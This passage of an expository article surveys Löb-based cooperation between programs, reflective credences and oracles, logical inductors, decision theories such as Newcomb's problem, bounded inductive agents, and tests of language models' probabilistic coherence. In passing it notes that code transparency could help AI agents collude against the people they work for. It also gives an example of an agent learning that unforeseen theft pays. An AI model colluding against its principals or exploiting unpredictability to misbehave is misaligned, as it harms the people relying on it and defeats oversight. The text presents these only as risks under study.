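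The same argument can also produce defection. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule seems more trusting than FairBot's. If "both defect" were provable, both programs would find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, "both defect" is therefore provable, so they defect.

FairBot may search forever, so a practical version must stop after checking proofs up to some length *k*. Andrew Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which implies that two copies of the limited program cooperate once *k* is large enough. Critch assumed, among other things, that the system can verify a proof with a second proof at most proportional in length to the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game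 Theory* (2026) shows that the second proof's length only needs to be polynomial in the length of the first.

Nobody yet has a good estimate of how large *k* must be, and *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem. It also describes a simpler approach, in which each program usually simulates the other and copies the result, but occasionally cooperates without running a simulation. If each program does the latter 5% of the time, a chain of simulations includes 20 programs on average, the last of which cooperates and is copied by the rest. The same work warns that this kind of transparency could help AI agents collude against the people they work for.

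### Credences with a small margin of error

Proof is all or nothing, and Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Barász used this to give an agent almost complete knowledge of its own credences. Their reflection principle says that for any sentence φ and any rational numbers *a* and *b*,

$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

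An agent with a credence of 0.3 in φ is therefore certain that this credence is between 0.29 and 0.31. The same holds for any smaller margin above zero, but the agent need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.3.

This small allowance is enough to deal with L, the sentence "this agent's credence in L is below one half". If the agent's credence in L were 0.3, it would be certain that its credence was below one half, and therefore that L was true. If the credence were 0.8, the agent would be certain that L was false. The only remaining value is exactly 0.5. The agent is then certain that its credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, but assigns only a 50% probability to its credence being below one half.

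Christiano and his colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, an extension of Brouwer's, to show that such credences exist. They paired each coherent assignment of credences to all sentences with the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every true interval statement about it. The principle holds for an assignment that belongs to its own set. The theorem guarantees that there is one, because each set is convex and the pairing is preserved under limits.

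The proof does not show how to calculate the credences, and no program could calculate them, because they are coherent over all of arithmetic. *Vingean Reflection* reports that the scheme is also subject to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Logical inductors achieve something similar and can, in principle, run on a computer. They set prices for sentences so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a new sentence for each day, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 0.80". If the price stayed well below 0.80, the sentences would be true and a trader could profit by buying them. If it stayed well above, they would be false and a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 0.80. A trader's orders must change continuously with the price,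 so it cannot switch suddenly from buying to selling at exactly 0.80.

An inductor also becomes accurate about its other current prices. If today's price for some sentence is 0.65, the price of "today's price for that sentence is between 0.60 and 0.70" approaches 1 as the days go by. The intervals can narrow over time, but the inductor never becomes exactly right about all its prices.

It also learns to defer to its later prices. Write $\mathbb{P}_n$ for the prices on day *n* and let *m* be a later day. Leaving out some technical details about the boundary, the theorem says that for large *n*,

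$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

For example, suppose an inductor gives a 40% chance that its price for φ will be above 0.90 in a year. Its price today for "φ is true and next year's price is above 0.90" should be at least about 0.36. Today's price for φ should also roughly equal the average price the inductor expects next year. If it expected the price to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

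A logical inductor treats its later probabilities as better informed than its current ones, even though it has not yet calculated them. This is much closer to ordinary trust than Löb's theorem allows for an agent that uses only proofs.

An inductor can also learn to trust its axioms. On day *n* it can consider the claim that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than *f*(*n*), where *f* is any computable function, however fast it grows. If arithmetic is consistent, the price of this claim approaches 1. The same is true for consistent systems stronger than the inductor's own. Unlike a program that simply assumes every system is consistent, an inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent ones, often long before anyone could find the contradiction. Because of Gödel's theorem, however, the price of "arithmetic is consistent", with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1.

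Like an inductor's other guarantees, these hold only for large enough *n*, so the inductor may have poor knowledge of itself for a very long time.

### Oracles that toss coins

A reflective oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. It is a hypothetical device that any program may consult, including programs that it is answering questions about. A question consists of a program M, which may toss coins, and a probability *p*. The oracle says whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*:

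$$O(M,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(M \text{ outputs } 1) > p \\ 0 & \text{if } P(M \text{ outputs } 0) > 1-p \\ \text{1 or 0 at random} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The oracle may use any odds in the last case. If M always outputs 0 or 1, that case arises only when the probability of a 1 is exactly *p*.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced these oracles in 2015 and proved, again with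 a fixed-point theorem, that a single set of answer probabilities can be consistent for all programs at once.

No real program can replace the oracle. The contrary program could estimate how likely the replacement was to answer "yes", then output 0 if "yes" seemed more likely and 1 otherwise. Its output would then be fixed in advance, so the rule would require the replacement to give one particular answer every time. But the replacement would give the other answer about half the time or more.

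Agents with access to a reflective oracle can reason about one another as equals, but they can still procrastinate. Suppose each agent in the endless line must press the button unless the oracle gives probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. If the oracle gave less than 1 to "agent 5 or a later agent presses", it would also have to give less than 1 to "agent 6 or a later agent presses". Agent 5 would then have to press, which would make the first statement certain. To be consistent, the oracle must therefore give probability 1 to a later agent pressing, at every point in the line, so no agent has to press and perhaps none does.

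### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

An agent can trust its later beliefs without trusting what it will do. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red button and a green one. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and has it choose again. It gets 10 dollars if it chooses green both times, 5 dollars if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that each time, it is 90% confident that it chooses red the other time. Red then has an expected value of 4.50 dollars and green only 1 dollar, so it chooses red twice. Its beliefs about its own choices were right, but they led it to get 5 dollars instead of 10.

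Demski and colleagues study when an agent would not want to modify its own later behaviour. It is easy to prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance would not want to, but such an agent never has to trust a decision it has not yet made. They therefore consider an agent that makes each decision separately and knows only that its later decisions will maximise expected utility by the same rule. They prove that this agent will never strictly prefer to modify itself if several assumptions hold. The world must respond to the agent's behaviour and not to how its code is written, its separate decisions must not conflict as they do in the button example, and each modification may change only one later response.

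The most demanding assumption is that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* finds that errors in this valuation do not grow, so if the agent undervalues its later choice by at most 0.1, modifying itself can look at most 0.1 better than leaving itself alone. To trust itself fully, the agent would need the error to shrink to zero as it learns, for every possible modification.

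Logical inductors might supply more realistic estimates, but Demski and colleagues explain why it is hard to build this agent from one. The agent needs to consider what it would do in each state of belief it might reach. At any time, an inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that also has coherent beliefs about these longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would be enough for a better theorem, but they have not proved it.

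*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a lower standard for AI systems that improve themselves. A system needs to trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period, so it never has to prove its own soundness. The time limit also rules out endless procrastination, but small errors could still add up if each of many successors approves the next.

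## How should an agent choose when it is part of the world it is predicting?

An agent that trusts its own reasoning can use it to predict its own decisions, and this makes deciding harder. To maximise expected utility, an agent compares what would happen if it took each of several actions. If it already knows which one it will take, it has to reason about what would follow from actions it knows it won't take.

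Alexei, the video game player in Demski and Garrabrant, never has this difficulty. His game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can run it in his head with one sequence of presses, then with another, and pick the best. Emmy has no such function. She has one world, and the action she takes is just another fact about it. If she is certain that she will not do A, the usual formula for the probability of a result B given A breaks down:

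$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Emmy needs counterfactuals about her own actions, and it is surprisingly easy to design an agent that gets them badly wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent cares only about money and can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant give it a program that looks sensible. The program can refer to its own code and to the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the 5, it gets *x*, and if it takes the 10, it gets *y*". If it proves such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

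If the program searches long enough, it takes the 5. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find a proof that favours the 5, and take the 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
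4. This shows that if P is provable, then P is true. The agent's proof system can verify this argument, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Everything the agent has proved is true, but "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true only because the agent never takes the 10. "If it takes the 10, it gets a million" is true for the same reason. Neither further thought nor experience corrects the mistake.

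One possible fix is for the agent to search for any proof of what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest. In this world the genuine proof is very short, so the agent takes the 10. But in a more complicated world the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do removes the division by zero, but does not make its counterfactuals sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because its circuits would be damaged, so it keeps turning left whatever is on the right.

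People have no trouble choosing the 10 over the 5. They may have odd ideas about what would have to be true for them to take the 5 ("I'd have to be blind"), but these ideas are harmless because they count against the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant think people are doing something here that nobody yet understands.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published a harder case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

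The formula for expected utility takes as given $P_A(o)$, the probability of outcome *o* if the agent performs act A. The rival answers differ in how they define it.

| Decision theory | What $P_A(o)$ means | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The probability of *o* if something outside the world intervened to make the agent do A | Both boxes |
| Evidential | The probability of *o* given the news that the agent does A | One box |
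| Functional | The probability of *o* if the agent's decision procedure outputs A wherever anyone runs it | One box |
| Updateless | The probability of *o* under a whole plan that includes A, judged before the agent observes anything | One box |

Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is already in them. If the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is *q*, taking only that box has an expected value of 1,000,000*q* dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more. But agents that reason this way nearly always leave with 1,000 dollars, while agents that take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million. Defenders of the theory answer that the predictor rewards irrational people.

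That answer is less convincing for a case that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in every box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain money, so a causal buyer gives some box at least an even chance of being full, values it at $1.50 or more, and buys it. That box contains $0.75 on average, so the buyer loses an average of $0.25 and would have lost nothing by declining.

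Evidential decision theory handles both cases. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's expected payoff is 990,000 dollars given that it takes one box and 11,000 given that it takes both. The standard objection is that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, so the theory seems to advise against it, even though giving it up would not prevent cancer. The theory's defenders reply that smokers who have noticed the craving already have this evidence, and learn nothing more about their genes by smoking.

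Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, tries to avoid both kinds of mistake. The predictor in effect ran the agent's decision procedure, so a different output would have meant a different prediction, but not different genes. However, a decision procedure is a fixed mathematical function, so asking what would follow if its output were different is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. The five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can answer such questions. It is also unclear how much control an agent has over a rough copy of itself.

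Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If the card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if Bob knows that Alice shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents a game on average, while always hiding her card costs only 25 cents, so an updateless Alice hides her card even when it is low.

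A critic can say that this Alice gives up 25 cents for the sake of a situation she knows is not real. Demski and Garrabrant worry, more practically, that her approach requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation she might meet. If an agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, no earlier version of it could have planned for all of them.

### An offer with no correct answer

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) turns the seller's trick into the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a choice between two options. The first pays ½ for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the first, and 0 otherwise.

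Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, so that it knows its own choice and what each option is worth.

| What the agent takes | Value of the certain option | Value of the other option | What it should have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certain ½ | ½ | 1 | The other option |
| The other option | ½ | 0 | The certain ½ |

Whatever the agent does, it knows the alternative is better, so no such agent can always choose the best option. A simple program that takes the ½ every time does as well as any deterministic program can. It seems fair to blame the theory rather than the agent. The example is artificial, but two players who can read each other's code and each gain by outguessing the other are in much the same position.

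### Promises and records

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption that even the options an agent does not take have values. Their boundedly rational inductive agent faces an endless series of decisions. In round *t* it takes an option from a finite list, states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It learns from a collection of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$.

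The agent must meet two conditions. It must not overestimate, which means that its estimates cannot stay above its rewards on average:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \leq 0$$

It must also cover every hypothesis. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in any round where $h_t$ is greater than $e_t$. If this happens only finitely often, the agent owes the hypothesis nothing. If it happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by taking its recommendation in some set of rounds M, and must have found that it breaks its promises. In the rounds where the hypothesis outpromises the agent, its record up to that point must tend to minus infinity:

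$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \leq T}(r_t - h_t) \to -\infty$$

An agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise for ever only if the hypothesis has a bad and steadily worsening record.

These conditions determine what the agent does in the long run if it faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer repeatedly. One hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises ½. That option always pays exactly ½, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and it can outpromise the agent only finitely often. From some point on, the agent must therefore estimate at least ½, and because it may not overestimate, it must also earn at least ½ on average. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the certain ½ in a share of rounds that approaches 100%. A hypothesis that recommends the other option and promises 1 will outpromise the agent forever, but each test lowers its record by 1, so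 the agent can test it less and less often.

The agent also learns to bet sensibly on digits of π. Suppose that in round *t* it can either take a known amount $x_t$ or receive the 2ᵗth binary digit of π as its reward. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises $x_t$. The agent always receives that amount when it follows the recommendation, so its estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict these digits, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.50 on average, so its record improves by about 0.01 per test. The same holds for promises even closer to one half, so the agent must estimate at least one half in the long run. To earn what it estimates, it has to take the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and the known amount when it is above. If $x_t$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this earns an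 average of 0.625 per round, while always making the same choice earns only 0.50.

Without promises, an agent that just repeated whatever had earned high rewards could be misled by when it happened to run its tests. Suppose half the rounds offer a choice between rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, and the other half offer 0.6 or 0.9. One policy always takes the larger reward, and another takes 0.4 in low-reward rounds but 0.6 in high-reward rounds. If the agent tests the first policy only in low-reward rounds and the second only in high-reward rounds, the better policy earns 0.4 per round and the worse one earns 0.6. Promises avoid this problem because the agent judges a hypothesis against what it promised for that particular round.

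### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommended action and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. In round *n*, hypothesis *i* also gets an allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²).

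Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but very slowly. Over a million rounds, hypothesis 1 receives about 14.4 and all the hypotheses together receive about 24. No hypothesis's balance can fall below zero, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 24 in total, or 0.00002 a round. The auction also guarantees coverage. A hypothesis can promise more than the agent's estimate only when its balance is too small to bid what it promises, which means it has lost nearly all the allowance it has received.

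In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the risky option and promises a reward of 1, while hypothesis 2 recommends the certain ½ and promises ½. After the first few rounds, hypothesis 2 can always afford to bid ½, and it gets back what it pays. Hypothesis 1 has to bid at least ½ to win and loses its whole bid each time it wins, so it can win only about 30 of the first million rounds.

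Whatever its design, the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. A hypothesis with enough time to calculate the agent's choice could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. It would forever promise more than the agent expects from its own choice, and the agent could never test it because it would never take the recommended option.

More generally, if an easily identified option gives at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. In a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box always pays a million dollars, so the agent learns to take one box. In problems of this type, its choices generally agree with evidential decision theory, but it learns them without being given the conditional probabilities.

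### Two such agents in a game

Suppose two of these agents repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. (The theory would rescale these payoffs to between 0 and 1.) A player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem, meaning a result that allows a wide range of outcomes. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves with a fixed action, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents comes as close to it as desired. Conversely, in any pair of such agents, each averages at least its guaranteed amount in the long run, provided both cover at least the simplest hypotheses.

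The agents can therefore cooperate in nearly every round. In the proof, each agent might always estimate that it will earn 1.5. In most rounds they both cooperate and earn 2. In a small share of rounds, one agent tests every hypothesis that predicts more than 1.5. The other agent defects in exactly those rounds, so neither agent ever tests defection against a cooperating opponent. Each test earns at most 1, which is less than the hypothesis predicted, so the hypothesis's record keeps falling.

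This proves that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Cooperation depends on one agent's tests happening to match the other's punishments, and the same theorem allows pairs that average barely more than 1. Still, these agents differ from agents that learn by minimising regret, which necessarily end up defecting.

The theory is myopic. An agent tries to earn as much as it can in the current round, whatever this does to later ones, so protecting future rewards cannot be why the agents cooperate. A robot that drained its battery today for a slightly larger reward would satisfy both conditions. The guarantees also hold only in the limit. An agent could choose badly for the first billion rounds and keep making mistakes after that, as long as they become rare. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They argue that no theory could specify the best way to use, for example, ten hours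 of computing on any given problem, so they require only that the agent learn. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality requires the best program from the start, but someone then has to find it.

### Forced exploration

Another way to build a bounded agent is to use a logical inductor's prices as the agent's credences and have it take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Scott Garrabrant described the main obstacle in 2017. Suppose the inductor's initial prices imply that taking the 10-dollar bill would yield nothing. The agent then keeps taking the 5. The price of "the agent takes the 10" falls towards zero, so the estimate of what would happen if it took the 10 becomes a ratio of two tiny prices. A trader with a better estimate cannot profit from correcting this one, because a bet on what happens if the agent takes the 10 never pays out.

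The agent can avoid this problem through forced exploration, taking each action at random in a small share of rounds. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. With such a rule, it soon learns that the 10-dollar bill is worth 10.

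Exploration reveals what happens when an agent does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, interviewed by someone who can read its source code. A rare random theft might pay well, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might excuse it as a freak event. If the agent learned from such thefts that stealing pays and adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

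Oesterheld and colleagues give a numerical version of Newcomb's problem. Option A gives a reward of ¼ + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses A. Option B always gives *p*/4 more than A.

| Probability of choosing A | A pays | B pays | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.2575 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

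An agent that explores at random finds that B yields more than A at every value of *p*, so it moves to B, tries A 1% of the time, and ends up with about a third of the reward it could have had. An agent that minimises regret does the same. The auction agent also explores forever, but it is deterministic, so its exploratory choices are as predictable as its others. This means *p* is always 0 or 1 and A yields 0.75 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take A.

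Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but object that a theory of rational choice should not depend on their ability to do so. This objection seems right where other agents respond to what an agent is disposed to do, but forced exploration works well enough in the many problems where nobody is predicting the agent.

### Agents that predict one another

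A Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment positive probability. This condition is hard to meet with several agents, because each agent's behaviour depends on what it believes about the others. Suppose two players of repeated rock, paper, scissors each have a list of policies the other might follow, and the lists contain only policies that play the same move for ever. Each player's best policy is then to watch the opponent's first move and afterwards play whatever beats it. But this policy may change moves after the first round, so it is not on the opponent's list. If both players add it to their lists, their best policies change again and may still be missing. To meet the condition, the lists must be a fixed point, meaning that they contain the best replies that agents with those lists would compute.

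The difficulty matters because Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium when they play the same game repeatedly and see every move, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to what the others actually do.

The most direct way to apply Solomonoff's universal predictor here is to have it predict the agent along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent of this type, called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI looks for programs that turn its actions into percepts, whereas joint AIXI treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for programs that print the whole sequence. Its actions therefore count as evidence about which program is running, which makes it an evidential agent.

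Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment. Suppose each percept copies the action just before it, so that action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 0 brings nothing. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter showed that for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor's credence in the correct percept keeps dropping below a fixed level under 1. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is not known whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance.

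This failure is less serious than it sounds, because a hypothetical adversary chooses the actions that cause it. No computable rule can produce these actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. But joint AIXI, like ordinary AIXI, is not on its own list of hypotheses, and no theorem guarantees that it will learn to predict its own actions.

### Choosing a universe

In the framework that Meulemans and colleagues published in November 2025, agents still predict actions and percepts together, but they consider a larger set of hypotheses. They have credences over universes, where a universe is a law that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. After each step, the agent conditionalises on its own action as well as its percept. It chooses the action that would be the best news about which universe it is in.

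Meulemans and colleagues proved that if an agent's prior has a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions about itself and about other agents that are predicting it. In repeated games with visible moves and known payoffs, such agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs and those beliefs match what happens. If agents believe that their own choices carry no information about anyone else's, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's. Otherwise, the equilibrium allows outcomes that a Nash equilibrium does not, such as cooperation between two copies of an agent in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot also cooperates with its copy, but has to read its opponent's code to do so.

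In one of their examples, two identical agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round. Each agent's prior gives some weight to facing an exact copy and the rest to facing an independent player drawn from the same range of policies. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once an agent's credence that it faces a copy exceeds one half.

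Suppose each agent starts with a 10% credence that the other is a copy of itself. Both defect, and each matching move raises that credence. How fast it rises depends on how common defection is among the policies they consider. Suppose 5% of the policies defect for ever against a defector, and half of the others still defecting stop each round. The credence then reaches about 40% after three rounds and just over 50% after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If 20% of the policies defect for ever instead, the credence never rises above about 36% and the agents never cooperate. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends only on the prior.

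Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours cooperation between copies of an agent. A program for a universe with two copies has to describe the agent only once, so it is roughly half as long as a program for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They proved that Solomonoff's prior always links an agent's policy to its environment, and that for some universes the link is arbitrarily strong. This supports giving some weight to universes with copies, but the prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, so the weight may not be enough to make the agent cooperate.

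It was also necessary to show that a suitable list of universes exists. One construction uses reflective oracles to produce a list that contains every computable universe and also universes containing agents that reason with the same list, so the grain of truth no longer has to be assumed. Another construction uses a new kind of oracle, which answers questions only about the predictions of the universal mixture itself. It stays closer to Solomonoff's original idea because it does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt, but all the agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Both constructions give the agents unlimited computation, so they solve the problem of mutual prediction but not the problem of agents that are smaller than their world.

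Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential rule on the grounds that nothing outside the universe sets an agent's action. The action is part of how the universe unfolds, and an agent that ignored what its action reveals would predict less well. This is a good argument about prediction, but it may not settle how to choose, since the smoker in the earlier example also predicts well by treating smoking as bad news.

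The rule also makes AIXI's problem with dogmatic priors worse. The agents must give every action a positive probability after every history. This prevents the division by zero but does not make their expectations reasonable, as the agent that always turns left shows. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some beliefs would make such an agent keep following that policy forever. With those beliefs, the agent would take any departure from the policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

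## Do today's AI systems follow the Bayesian rules?

Unlike universal predictors and reflective oracles, which exist only in theory, language models can give us probabilities and choices to check against the Bayesian rules. Researchers have tested whether models' stated probabilities are coherent, whether those probabilities change with evidence as Bayes' rule requires, and whether models' choices fit a utility function. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

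An AI system's failure to follow the Bayesian rules counts against the theory as a prediction of how AI systems behave, but not as a standard, just as a pupil's wrong answer doesn't count against arithmetic. To challenge the standard, a critic would need cases where systems did better by breaking the rules, and so far most of the evidence suggests that they do worse.

### Betting against a forecaster

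In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for bets that would guarantee a profit against a model's forecasts. By de Finetti's theorem, such bets exist exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, so the test works without knowing how any forecast turned out. They tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (each one stock on one date), using 365,100 queries. They gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return, measured in standard deviations, would fall in a given range. The basic test had 14 such questions, each in a separate session.

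The measure of incoherence is again the guaranteed profit per unit staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \leq 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is the bettor's worst result for a given set of stakes, and a linear program finds the stakes that maximize it.

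In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to only 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps 0.0111. That 0.0111 is also the smallest margin of error that would explain the answers. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent.

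The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of Mistral Small 3.2's answers coherent would mean changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. But a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

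The incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, the model studied most closely, depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and rose much more when they said their gut feeling was "around 70%". It also rose when the prompt told the model to start by counting past returns in each range, which sounds like good advice. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The incoherence nearly disappeared when the model got all 14 questions in a single query.

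Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about future events in politics, technology and other areas. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, usually more than half of the sets of answers were open to a Dutch book. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

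So these models can apply the rules of probability when related questions appear in the same conversation, but they don't seem to draw on one stable set of credences across conversations. It may be more natural to treat each conversation, rather than the whole model, as the agent. Much of the incoherence would then count as disagreement between agents, but a company whose customers each ask one question in a new session could still give them inconsistent answers.

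### Reasoning through an unknown cause

A harder test is to ask for a probability that depends on something the model has to infer. The law of total probability says that an agent's credence in X must equal the average of its credences in X under each possible explanation $z$, weighted by how likely it thinks each explanation is:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) puts these questions to seven frontier models in separate calls. In one problem, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each source is careful or careless. Given their track records, the correct probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The weighted average is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, so a model that gives these answers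 should also give 0.307 when asked directly for the probability that the plant will close.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the average in log-odds, a scale on which a gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap in log-odds | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
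| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

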